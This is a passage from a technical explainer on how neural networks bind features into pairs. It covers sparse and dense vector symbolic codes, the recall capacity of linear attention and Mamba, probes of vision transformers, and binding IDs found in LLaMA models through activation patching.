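The tensor product of the sparse vectors $a$ and $b$ has entries $a_l b_k$, at most $K^2$ of which are nonzero. The products $\Phi_l \odot \Psi_k$ in the sum are fixed, so $x \odot y$ is the tensor product multiplied by a fixed matrix whose columns are these products, one for each of the $M^2$ pairs of features. This matrix is a dictionary of pairs, and it compresses the tensor product's $M^2$ entries into $d$.

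Whether the code is dense therefore depends on the basis. All eight entries of Alice ⊙ France in the example are nonzero, so the vector is fully dense across units, but it is a single active feature in the dictionary of pairs. A text that states ten pairs activates ten columns of that dictionary, just as it would activate ten units in a conjunctive code with one unit per pair, so the dense code is that conjunctive code in superposition.

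But this sparse basis needs a million columns for 1,000 people and 1,000 places. Alice ⊙ France is not similar to either Alice or France, so an SAE that describes activity as a sum of fixed directions would need a separate entry for each pair.

*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) also describes a sum of pairs as a matrix of pair vectors times a vector with a 1 for each pair present and 0s elsewhere. It proves that if the code has enough dimensions, the length of the sum is very likely to be close to the length of that 0/1 vector. The squared length of the sum is therefore roughly the number of pairs it contains. Single features can be treated as pairs by binding each one to a vector of all 1s.

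For the dense and sparse codes to be equivalent, it must be possible to recover the pairs from the compressed vector. Frady and colleagues prove a lemma that limits this. Suppose that the vectors of four people happen to satisfy Alice + Bob = Carol + Dan. Multiplying both sides by France gives

$$\text{Alice} \odot \text{France} + \text{Bob} \odot \text{France} = \text{Carol} \odot \text{France} + \text{Dan} \odot \text{France}$$

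so a text in which Alice and Bob live in France has the same code as one in which Carol and Dan do. Any such equation between the original vectors carries over to the pair vectors. If the smallest linearly dependent set in each original dictionary has $2K+1$ vectors, the dictionary of pairs has a dependent set that is no larger. It can then guarantee unique recovery of at most $K$ arbitrary pairs, although binding two vectors with $K$ features each produces $K^2$ of them.

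But those $K^2$ pairs combine every active feature of one vector with every active feature of the other, and a second lemma shows that patterns of this kind avoid the ambiguities found in the first lemma. It does not rule out other ambiguities, so Frady and colleagues also ran simulations with ten pairs of random dictionaries and 10,000 sparse vectors for each. Single sparse vectors could be recovered from about 40 dimensions, but their tensor products needed about 140. The dictionary of pairs also needed more dimensions than a fully random dictionary of the same size.

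When ten people are in ten different places, not every person is paired with every place, so the exemption in the second lemma does not apply. This matters little in practice for long random vectors, because small sets of them rarely satisfy an exact equation. But the lemma does show that multiplying two dictionaries cannot make a code more reliable than the original dictionaries.

Another method labels whole objects. To represent a green square and a blue circle, one multiplies the features of each object by a random vector for that object:

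$$\text{label}_1 \odot (\text{green} + \text{square}) + \text{label}_2 \odot (\text{blue} + \text{circle})$$

The sparse counterpart is a list that gives each object its own set of feature units. Here, four units are active in total. In the simulations, recovering such lists took no more dimensions than recovering a single sparse vector.

In both cases, the dense vector stays the same length while the sparse code it represents gets longer. The equivalence therefore does not show how to bind two sparse vectors into a sparse vector of the same length.

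### Reducing the tensor product to a sparse vector

The oldest method is context-dependent thinning, which Rachkovskij and Kussul (2001) describe in *Binding and Normalization of Binary Sparse Distributed Representations by Context-Dependent Thinning*. It first activates every unit that is active in either vector, and then removes some of them depending on which others are active. With $z$ for the combined vector and $\rho_k$ for fixed random reorderings of the units, the result is

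$$\langle z \rangle = z \wedge \big(\rho_1(z) \vee \rho_2(z) \vee \dots \vee \rho_T(z)\big)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". For two vectors with 20 of 1,000 units active, $z$ has about 40 active units. Each reordering keeps about 4% of them, so about 17 reorderings bring the number back to 20. Which of Alice's units survive depends partly on whether the other vector is France or Thailand, and this difference encodes the pairing.

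Unlike the product of two dense vectors, the thinned vector stays similar to both of its parts, so one can find the parts by comparing it with all known vectors, without unbinding. The number of reorderings $T$ controls a trade-off like the one between binding and generalisation in the monkey experiment. With a large $T$, nearly all units are kept and the code is close to additive. With a small $T$, the result depends more on the particular combination. *Efficient Context-Preserving Encoding and Decoding of Compositional Structures Using Sparse Binary Representations* lists some weaknesses of thinning: it ignores the order of the parts, it can be slow, and no simple operation removes Alice from the result to leave France.

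Frady and colleagues designed a second method that samples the tensor product directly. Output unit $l$ monitors a fixed selection of pairs of input units and becomes active if enough of them are active together:

$$c_l = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{i,j} W^l_{ij}\, a_i b_j \geq \theta, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $W^l_{ij}$ is 1 if the output unit monitors the pair $(i,j)$ and 0 if not. With a threshold of 1, each output unit has to monitor $d/K$ pairs for the output to be as sparse as the inputs. For 1,000 units, that is 50 of the million pairs when 20 units are active, and 100 when 10 are active. In this method, increasing population sparsity therefore reduces connection sparsity, because binding takes more connections when fewer units are active.

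This method loses information because some active inputs have no effect on the output. In the example, each of Alice's active units forms 20 active pairs with France's. The output units together monitor about one pair in 20, so with random sampling there is about a 36% chance that none of a given unit's pairs is monitored. Unbinding cannot recover such a unit because the output doesn't depend on it.

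### Sparse block codes

Block codes avoid this loss by restricting which units can be active together. Laiho, Poikonen and colleagues (2015) proposed using them for binding in *High-dimensional computing with sparse vectors*. The units form blocks of equal size, and exactly one unit is active in each block, so a vector can be described by listing the active unit's position in each block. To bind two vectors, one adds their positions block by block, wrapping around to 0 after the last position.

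With two blocks of ten units, numbered 0 to 9, let Alice be (3, 7) and France (5, 6):

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 7 |
| France | 5 | 6 |
| Bound pair | 3 + 5 = 8 | 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 3 |
| Bound pair minus Alice | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 7 = −4, which becomes 6 |

The bound vector is (8, 3). It has one active unit per block, as its parts do, and subtracting Alice's positions returns France exactly. This binding operation is circular convolution within each block. It is also a sampled tensor product, in which unit 8 of the first block responds to the ten pairs of positions that add up to 8 or 18, such as (3, 5) and (9, 9). Every active input unit belongs to exactly one active pair, and an output unit responds to that pair, so every active input contributes to the bound vector.

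Addition gives the same result in either order, so "Alice admires Bob" and "Bob admires Alice" get the same code without a further step, such as reordering the units of one vector before binding. Allowing only one active unit per block also reduces the number of possible vectors. With 1,000 units in 20 blocks of 50, there are about $10^{34}$ possible vectors, compared with about $3 \times 10^{41}$ if any 20 units could be active. Either number is far more than needed for a million pairs.

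Frady and colleagues compared four of these methods by binding vectors, unbinding them and correlating the result with the original. They varied the sparsity and added up to 16 other items to the bound vector. They did not test thinning, but describe it as lossy. The numbers of active units in the table are calculated for two random vectors, each with 20 of 1,000 units active.

| Method | Active units after binding | Recovery by unbinding |
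|---|---|---|
| Elementwise product | 0.4 on average | Very poor for sparse vectors, excellent for dense ones |
| Circular convolution | About 330 | Somewhat lossy |
| Context-dependent thinning | About 20 | Lossy |
| Sampled tensor product | About 20 | Somewhat lossy |
| Sparse block code | Exactly 20 | Lossless |

So binding can be sparse in principle. In a block code of this size, a bound pair activates 2% of the units, so the code is sparse across the population. Each unit is active for about one bound pair in 50, so the code is also sparse over each unit's lifetime. The connections are sparse as well, because each output unit depends on only 50 of the million possible pairs of input units. If a network detects each of these input pairs with an AND neuron that has two input weights, it needs 50,000 such neurons, whereas the full tensor product would need a million.

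### What happens when several pairs are added

All this applies only to one bound pair. Adding ten pairs in the same code of 1,000 units leaves about nine of the 50 units in each block active, or 18% of the vector. With 100 pairs, 87% of the vector is active. Analogies fill the blocks even faster. To answer "What is the dollar of Mexico?", Frady and colleagues bind Mexico's record to the inverse of the record for the United States. Each record is a sum of three pairs, for the country's name, capital and currency, so the result has nine terms, only three of them useful.

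Keeping only the most active unit in each block makes the sum sparse again. *Factorizers for Distributed Sparse Block Codes* (Hersche, Terzić and colleagues, 2023) defines addition for binary block codes this way. But this discards most of what the sum contained. With ten pairs, each pair keeps only about three of its 20 units on average. A lookup for Alice then finds about three matches with France, and about seven of 1,000 unrelated places have three or more by chance. With the full sum, France scores about 24 on average and an unrelated place about 4. A wider code would also make the sum sparse. With 20 blocks of 1,000 units, ten pairs activate only about 1% of the units, but the code then takes 20,000 units. A sum of pairs is already sparse in the dictionary of pairs, and it can also be sparse in terms of units if we discard information or use a wider code.

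This affects how much one can conclude from the good results of sparse codes in applications. Frady and colleagues found that block codes and dense VSAs had the same average accuracy, 0.80, on 121 classification datasets, with about 500 and 750 neurons respectively. But the block codes' input to the classifier was a sum of sparse bound pairs, one for each feature, and this sum was generally not sparse. In *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020), sparse binary vectors stored sets of items better than dense binary ones. The sparse vectors' accuracy jumped from very low to nearly perfect as the number of dimensions grew, presumably because the sums became denser and nothing thinned them afterwards.

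Recovering both parts of a pair when neither is known is harder than a lookup. With 1,000 people and 1,000 places, a simple search compares the bound vector with a million combinations. The method of Hersche and colleagues starts with a mixture of all candidates for each part. It repeatedly unbinds its current guess for the place from the bound vector to improve its guess for the person, and unbinds its guess for the person to improve its guess for the place. After each step it keeps only candidates that match well enough, and if none do, it tries a random selection. For a million combinations, it converged up to six times as fast as the best earlier method, which used dense vectors.

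This method handles sparse codes, but its intermediate guesses are not sparse. Hersche and colleagues let a block hold any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities for each position. They report that this makes the search faster and more accurate. A system can thus store a binding sparsely and still search the alternatives with dense vectors.

### Do trained networks learn such codes?

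These codes show that binding doesn't have to be dense. But researchers designed all of them by hand, so they don't show that a network would learn a sparse code from data. In 2020, Frady and colleagues still listed as future work the design of networks that learn sparse representations suitable for a VSA.

Hersche and colleagues came closest, by training image classifiers to output bound vectors in a block code. This let them replace the large final layer and remove 0.5% to 44.5% of the parameters while losing at most 4.46 percentage points of accuracy. Earlier methods for finding the parts of dense bound vectors lost up to 16.22% in accuracy when the vectors came from such networks. So gradient descent can produce something close to a block code. However, Hersche and colleagues chose the vectors for the parts in advance and trained the networks to match the products of those vectors. For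 ordinary photographs, classes could even be assigned to pairs arbitrarily, so the networks learned to name a pair more than to bind two things they had recognised separately.

The most direct evidence from language models is the equation that McCoy and colleagues fitted, in which a matrix $W$ transforms a sum of tensor products. But the elementwise product, circular convolution and block codes are all linear compressions of the tensor product, so a suitable $W$ can reproduce any of them. This means we can't tell from the good fit whether the models combine fillers and roles densely or sparsely.

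*Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) has a similar limitation. It translates the internal states of language models into vectors of 1s and −1s and reads them by elementwise multiplication. The dense code comes from the probe, so a successful reading shows that the information is present but not that the model stores it in this form.

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2025) argues that attention is an approximate VSA in which keys represent roles, values represent fillers, and comparing a query with the keys retrieves the matching filler. He expects this to work best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention concentrates on few positions. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure any learned code. The analogy is also loose when it comes to binding two vectors into one, because a transformer doesn't have to multiply keys and values into a single vector. It can keep "Alice lives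 in France" and "Bob lives in Thailand" at different token positions.

Findings of block structure also need careful interpretation, because "block" has two meanings. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that a dictionary of small subspaces describes the activity of vision networks better than the single directions of an SAE. Only a few of these blocks are active at once, but activity within a block can be dense. In a sparse block code, by contrast, every block is active, with a single active unit in each. *Structuring Sparsity* does not test binding, and it suggests that its method would not suit language if applied directly.

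*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to trace variables to their values in small symbolic programs learned to use its residual stream as an addressable memory. Such a network can bind a variable by storing its value where later layers can find it, without computing a product of the variable and value vectors.

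## How many bound pairs fit in one vector?

In a block code of 1,000 units, adding ten pairs made 18% of the units active, and adding 100 pairs made 87% active. Superposition seems to have a similar problem, which is the best argument for expecting binding to be dense. Each pair in a text adds at least one active feature, which interferes with reading all the others, and a long text can contain hundreds of pairs. A network that kept them all in one vector would lose the sparsity that superposition needs and would have to use a denser code.

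The argument is right that a fixed-length vector can hold only a limited number of bound pairs. But that limit is fairly large, and the code is still very sparse when the vector reaches it.

### Room for ten pairs and for a thousand

With 1,000 people and 1,000 places there are a million possible pairs. Specifying which ten of them a text states takes

$$\log_2 \binom{10^6}{10} \approx 178 \text{ bits}$$

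Storing ten pairs in a 4,096-dimensional vector takes only 0.04 bits per dimension. The decoding condition for superposition requires $C \cdot 10 \ln(10^5)$, or about $115 \cdot C$, dimensions. Even if $C$ were 10, that would be little more than a quarter of the vector. A linear decoder requires more dimensions, but ten pairs would still fit according to Vompa's formula.

With 1,000 pairs, the condition requires about $6{,}900 \cdot C$ dimensions, so the vector is too small when $C = 1$, even though only 0.1% of the million pair features are active. Superposition fails when too many features are active for the number of dimensions, even if they are a small fraction of the dictionary.

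A denser code would not solve the problem, because any code for 1,000 pairs out of a million has to carry about 11,400 bits, or 2.8 bits per dimension. According to Kleyko and colleagues, the best methods for recovering information from sums of random vectors reach about 1.4 bits per dimension. At that rate, 4,096 dimensions hold roughly 450 pairs, in the same range as the 545 the condition allows with $C = 1$. A maximally dense code could in principle hold more, but then no direction would stand for "Alice lives in France", and the network would have to decode the whole pattern to look up one person.

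### Dictionaries built from products

The decoding condition holds for dictionaries whose directions are random and independent of each other. A dictionary of pairs is different, because 2,000 vectors determine all million of its directions. Suppose that all vectors have entries of 1 and −1 and that a network binds by elementwise multiplication. Then

$$(\text{Alice} \odot \text{France}) \cdot (\text{Bob} \odot \text{France}) = \text{Alice} \cdot \text{Bob}$$

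because each of France's entries squares to 1. The same is true for Thailand and the other 998 places. In an independent dictionary, an unlucky overlap affects two directions, but here an overlap between Alice and Bob recurs for every place where they might live. This is the average-case version of the lemma that any exact equation between the original vectors carries over to the pairs.

Random vectors overlap little. With 4,096 dimensions, the vectors for two people typically overlap by about 0.016 of a vector's squared length, and the largest overlap between any two of 1,000 people's vectors is about 0.08. Simulations by Frady and colleagues also suggest only a moderate penalty. Learned vectors could overlap much more. If a network gives two similar people similar vectors, it will tend to confuse where they live, whatever the places are.

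### Read-out noise

The condition also assumes a decoder that searches for the best set of pairs. The simpler method is to multiply the sum by Alice's vector and pick the place that matches best. Let the vector be $s = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k \odot a_k$, where the $e_k$ and $a_k$ are random vectors of 1s and −1s, and let Alice be $e_1$. The score of the correct place is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i\, e_{1i}\, a_{1i} = 1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} e_{ki}\, a_{ki}\, e_{1i}\, a_{1i}$$

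Each product in the last sum is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average over $d$ entries therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and there is one such average for each of the other $n-1$ pairs. Variances add, so the total noise is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{d}}$$

compared with a signal of 1. Wrong places have nearly the same noise, but around a score of 0.

With $d = 4{,}096$, the noise is 0.05 for ten pairs, so no wrong place comes close to a score of 1. For 1,000 pairs it is 0.49. A single wrong place would still usually lose, but there are 999 of them, and the highest of 999 noise values is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or 1.6. The correct place usually scores lower than that. Kleyko and colleagues give a formula for the chance that the right one of $N$ candidates wins, which here is approximately

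$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\; \Phi\!\left(z + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)^{N-1} dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The table shows the results for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 candidate places.

| Pairs in the vector | Share of pair features active | Noise | Wrong place picked | Dimensions the condition asks for, with C = 1 |
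|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05 | Almost never | 115 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.16 | 0.3% | 920 |
| 200 | 0.02% | 0.22 | 11% | 1,700 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.35 | 64% | 3,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 88% | 6,900 |

At 500 pairs, matching mostly fails, although a search over all pairs might still succeed. Frady and colleagues note that the search fails abruptly once the condition no longer holds, while matching gets worse gradually.

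A useful approximation is that the highest of $N$ noise values is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations, so matching works as long as

$$n < \frac{d}{2 \ln N}$$

For 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 300 pairs. It grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But $n$ has to include everything else in the vector. If 100 unrelated features of the same strength are active, the noise for ten pairs rises from 0.05 to 0.16, which is still harmless.

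### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some language models really do keep all pairs in one place. Linear attention is a variant of attention without the exponential function, which lets a model compress everything it has read into one matrix of fixed size, called its state. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write its simplest form as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \leq t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

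where $k$, $v$ and $q$ are keys, values and queries. As *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out, this is Smolensky's tensor product code, with keys as roles and values as fillers, so overlapping keys interfere in the same way.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derived a capacity rule for Mamba, another kind of model with a fixed-size state. Their simplified version of it is linear attention with a short convolution in front, which puts each key at the same position as its value. Without the convolution, the simplified model failed completely. If the state has $N \times D$ entries and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the chance of recalling one of $n$ facts is approximately

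$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{n}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

when $n$ is much larger than $N$ and $D$. The two terms are the same as in the matching calculation above: the signal divided by the noise, and the height of the best wrong candidate. A slightly refined version predicted the accuracy of trained simplified models well. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after the researchers chose a constant to fit.

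Koren and colleagues also examined the simplified model's stored state, which looked random. When they multiplied it by matrices computed from the model's weights, they got a table with a row for each possible value and a column for each possible key. The entries were large for the pairs in the text and near zero elsewhere. In one setting, with 1,024 tokens and 16 facts, an ideal table has 16 ones among about a million entries. So a state that looks dense can be a sparse conjunctive code in another basis, in a trained network as well as in theory. However, linear attention always adds up products of keys and values, so the architecture leaves little room for learning any other kind of code.

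They also prove that, in any model with a fixed-size state, the number of bits in the state must grow at least in proportion to $n \log V$. This lower bound applies to both dense and sparse codes.

### How many pairs these models recall

In the standard test, multi-query associative recall, a model receives a list of random key-value pairs and must then return the values for several keys. The pairs are new each time, so the model can't memorise them during training. Lindqvist and Orvieto ran the test on small linear-attention models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. The models recalled about one pair for every 32 entries in the state, so a state of 1,024 entries held about 32 pairs. Changing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference if the state stayed the same size. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each pair took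 36 entries, 12.5% more, which is close to the 15% increase in the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Accuracy fell gradually as they added pairs, as expected with matching.

From this ratio, they predicted that one layer of their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs, and they trained single layers of that size to check. With 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, simple linear attention recalled 3,018. A variant called DeltaNet, which partly erases a key's old value before writing a new one, recalled 3,442. If half of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were keys and half were values, 256 million pairs were possible, and the text contained 0.0016% of them.

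*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports a result of similar size for another design with a fixed-size state. A two-layer model with 8,192 state entries recalled 73% of 256 pairs, which the paper reports as 0.55 bits per entry. That figure includes the information in both the key and the value, but the query already supplies the key. Counting only the value gives about 0.27 bits per entry.

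Language models of this type recall much less from ordinary text than these numbers would allow. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters and had them repeat a passage of 2,048 tokens, predicting each next token of the copy. A transformer got 95.4% of the tokens right and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than when it had not seen the passage. After training on copying, the same model reached 99.8% with a state of the same size, so a lack of room did not cause its earlier failure. However, the extra training reduced its accuracy on unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

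They suspect that ordinary text gives too little practice. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample completed a rare two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same text. A gentler method repeated some sentences during training and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. This closed the gap with a normally trained transformer on distant repetitions of this kind, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

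*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) also finds that pretrained models use their memory poorly. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, a few directions carried most of the strength of the state. Boesch and Wee (2026) report a more extreme example in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, which is preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Models that could recall 32 pairs performed at chance when they had to find one of four pairs among distractors. Gradually increasing the distance between the pairs and the question during training raised one model's accuracy from 2% to 100% with the same architecture, although only seven of ten training runs succeeded. A trained model may therefore fail to recall a pair because it never learned to keep it, so its failure is weak evidence that a sparse code could not have held the pair.

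### Transformers don't need to add the pairs together

Transformers avoid most of this problem because they can leave each pair at its own token position. A model of width 4,096 represents a 1,000-token text with about four million numbers per layer, and uses more for longer texts. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), ordinary attention recalled at least 99.9% of pairs at every number of pairs tested, while gated linear attention needed a larger state as the number of pairs increased.

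A transformer sometimes still has to combine several pairs in one vector. To answer "Who lives in Europe?", it may need to collect several people and places at the last position. By the numbers above, ten pairs would fit there easily. But those numbers don't show whether a trained network actually preserves pairings in a single vector, and the best measurements of that come from vision.

### One vector for a whole image

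Huang and colleagues tested vision transformers on images with many coloured shapes. Eight colours and eight shapes gave 64 possible objects. For each image, they picked six colours and six shapes and placed 18 of the 36 resulting combinations at random positions. On their test images, specifying which objects were present took 39.9 bits. Of these, 7.0 bits specified which colours and shapes were present, and the remaining 32.9 specified how they were paired.

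They then trained probes, small models that predict from the network's vectors whether each object is present. They used the probes' remaining uncertainty to estimate how much information the vectors contain. The table shows the results for DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision transformer.

| Vectors | Probe | Binding information, of 39.9 bits | Beyond the features, of 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
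| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 31.0 |

When an object was present, the attention probe almost always gave the highest weight to a patch showing that object.

Lack of room can't explain the losses in the summary vector. It has 1,024 dimensions, so it could give each of the 64 possible objects its own orthogonal direction. A linear probe would then read the pairings perfectly, but the actual probe found almost nothing beyond the features. The summary vector does contain pairings, but mostly not as one direction for each combination, which is the kind of feature an SAE is meant to find.

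Huang and colleagues also restricted the quadratic probe to one matrix $U$ for each colour and one matrix $V$ for each shape. To test for a green square, the probe computes the inner product of $U_{\text{green}}\,x$ and $V_{\text{square}}\,x$. The restriction raised the probe's loss by only 2.4 bits, so the code for pairings seems to follow a common rule.

The labelled sums from vector symbolic architectures would behave in much this way. Let $x$ be such a sum for a green square and a blue circle, with each object's features multiplied by that object's own label and all vectors made of 1s and −1s. If the labels change from image to image, no fixed linear probe can use them. But a label multiplied by itself is 1 everywhere, so squaring the entries of $x$ removes it and leaves the products of features that share a label:

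$$\sum_i x_i^2\, \text{green}_i\, \text{square}_i \approx 2d, \qquad \sum_i x_i^2\, \text{green}_i\, \text{circle}_i \approx 0$$

The probe results are compatible with such a code but don't show that the network uses it, because a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. Probes can also miss information, so the conclusion that the summary vector holds less than half of the binding information assumes that the deep network probe found nearly all that the vector holds. This is plausible because that probe did only slightly better than the much smaller quadratic probe.

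These images are also unusually crowded, with 18 of 64 possible objects present, or 28%. When Huang and colleagues tested another model, CLIP, on scenes with one to seven colours and shapes, the share of binding information they could recover fell as the scenes became more complex, but much more slowly than the number of possible pairings grew.

They also joined the summary vector to the average of the patch vectors. In CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects, three models retained 61% to 69% of the binding information beyond the features. Binding was harder when objects hid each other. In a simpler set of CLEVR scenes, DINOv2-Large retained 59% when the camera was high above the objects, but only 45% when it was low and more of them were hidden. For photographs from the Visual Genome dataset, the three models retained 40% to 47%. So even in realistic scenes, a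 network that averages its patch vectors loses much of the pairing, although the separate vectors may still contain it.

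## How do language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity?

Language models keep a separate vector at every token position, so they can avoid the information lost by averaging vectors into one. But they still have to link the vector for "France" to the one for "Alice".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the first account of this in terms of binding IDs. They proposed that the model numbers the pairs and adds a mark for the number $k$ to both members of pair $k$. If $e$ is the entity and $a$ its attribute, the activity at their tokens is

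$$Z_E = f(e) + b(k), \qquad Z_A = f'(a) + b'(k)$$

Here $f(e)$ depends only on the entity, $f'(a)$ only on the attribute, and $b(k)$ and $b'(k)$ only on the number of the pair. The marks $b(k)$ and $b'(k)$ can be different vectors, so Alice and France share a number but not necessarily a direction. Each $Z$ covers all layers at its position, so a binding ID is a stack of vectors, one per layer. To answer a question about Alice, the model searches for the attribute whose mark has the same number as hers.

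### Why these sums keep the pairing

Binding IDs are an additive code, so they would not preserve the pairing if everything ended up in one vector. The sum

$$f'(\text{France}) + b'(0) + f'(\text{Thailand}) + b'(1)$$

stays the same if the countries trade marks. But the model does not need to form this sum, because each country has its own token:

| Token | Alice in France, Bob in Thailand | Alice in Thailand, Bob in France |
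|---|---|---|
| Alice | $f(\text{Alice}) + b(0)$ | $f(\text{Alice}) + b(0)$ |
| First country | $f'(\text{France}) + b'(0)$ | $f'(\text{Thailand}) + b'(0)$ |
| Bob | $f(\text{Bob}) + b(1)$ | $f(\text{Bob}) + b(1)$ |
| Second country | $f'(\text{Thailand}) + b'(1)$ | $f'(\text{France}) + b'(1)$ |

Each vector contains only one item and one mark, so it is clear which mark belongs to which item. The code therefore doesn't need the terms for specific combinations that binding required in the monkey experiment.

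The code also needs few vectors. In the earlier example with 1,000 people and 1,000 places, it can bind up to ten pairs with 20 vectors for the marks, plus the vectors for the people and places. Like the tensor product, it can bind pairs that never occurred in training.

### Swapping the marks

Feng and Steinhardt tested the account on LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta. They gave it short texts saying that two people live in the capitals of two countries, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the two lives in. Because the texts named only the countries, the model had to match the person to a country and also recall its capital.

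They began with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. When they replaced the activity at "France" with the activity at the first country in another text, the model gave that country's capital as Alice's home and still answered correctly about Bob. So the activity at the country's token contains both the country and whatever links it to Alice.

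Language models do not seem to link an attribute to its entity by token position. The LLaMA architecture applies position information inside each attention layer, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a token's apparent position while keeping its residual stream. Swapping the positions of the two people hardly changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured the later country regardless of which person it belonged to.

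To manipulate the marks themselves, they averaged the difference between second and first entities over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the names and leaves $b(1) - b(0)$. Adding this difference to the first entity and subtracting it from the second swaps their marks but not their names. The same method works for attributes. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the original text, after a correction for attributes it tends to give regardless of the question. The last column repeats the test with random vectors of the same length.

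| Marks swapped | Question about the first entity | Question about the second entity | Random vectors, first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

In the last row, the second swap undid the effect of the first, because Alice and France again had the same number. If the swaps had merely damaged the vectors, two should have done more harm than one.

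The altered pairings also affected further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour a person likes. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 after one swap and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 after both. Results were similar to those of the original task for statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", whichever part the question asked for.

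This is strong evidence that the model uses the marks, but weaker evidence that the sum is exact, since an average difference could control the answer even if each name and mark also had a small interaction term. The random control is also limited, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to most directions the model uses. Other, less arbitrary directions could still matter.

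### Marks from one task work in another

If the model had learned a separate mark for each kind of statement, the number of marks would grow with the number of relations. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt removed the marks from texts with three people and countries and inserted differences estimated on other tasks.

| Source of the marks | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
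| All people first, then all countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No marks | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Chance performance is 0.33. Marks from lists in which all the people come before all the countries work almost as well as the task's own marks, so the marks cannot depend on a person and their country being in the same clause. Results were worst for the biographies, but their attributes are about a sentence long, and the method changes marks at single tokens.

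This transfer is hard to explain with a conjunctive code that has an unrelated direction for each pair, because a difference between vectors for people and foods would then be useless for people and countries. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and the swaps worked better in larger models.

But one task needed a different explanation. They gave tulu-13b, a model further trained on instructions, a list that paired letters with the options "Negative" and "Positive", followed by a film review to classify. Under the binding ID account, the activity at the word "Negative" should contain that option and its line number, but not its letter. They replaced the activity at the last token of each option word and the white space after it with activity from a text in which the letters were swapped. This switched nearly all the answers,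 even though these tokens and their order were the same in both texts.

So the vectors at the options contained the letters themselves, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. The experiment does not distinguish a conjunctive code from a plain sum of a vector for the letter and one for the option. Because each option has its own token, either would produce the same result.

### From separate marks to an order

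The formula doesn't specify whether the marks are unrelated directions, one for each number, or points along a common scale. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the marks of two pairs with various linear combinations of the differences between known marks. Accuracy was near chance (50%) when the two new marks were close together and consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations outside the range of the original marks. So the model seems to distinguish marks by their distance in a continuous space, without needing a fixed vector for each number.

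In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the main direction in this kind of space represents the order in which a text mentions things. They gave Llama2-7B texts that put one object in each of seven boxes (e.g. "The coffee is in Box Z") and asked what one of the boxes contained. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the activity at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers, the first component was larger for boxes mentioned later and contained almost all the information about the boxes' order.

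When they moved Box Z's vector along this direction in equal steps, the model named later and later objects:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object at that place in the order | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| The model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

Each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within a range or skips one. The averages over 1,000 texts for each of six relations showed the same pattern, and three steps favoured the object three places later.

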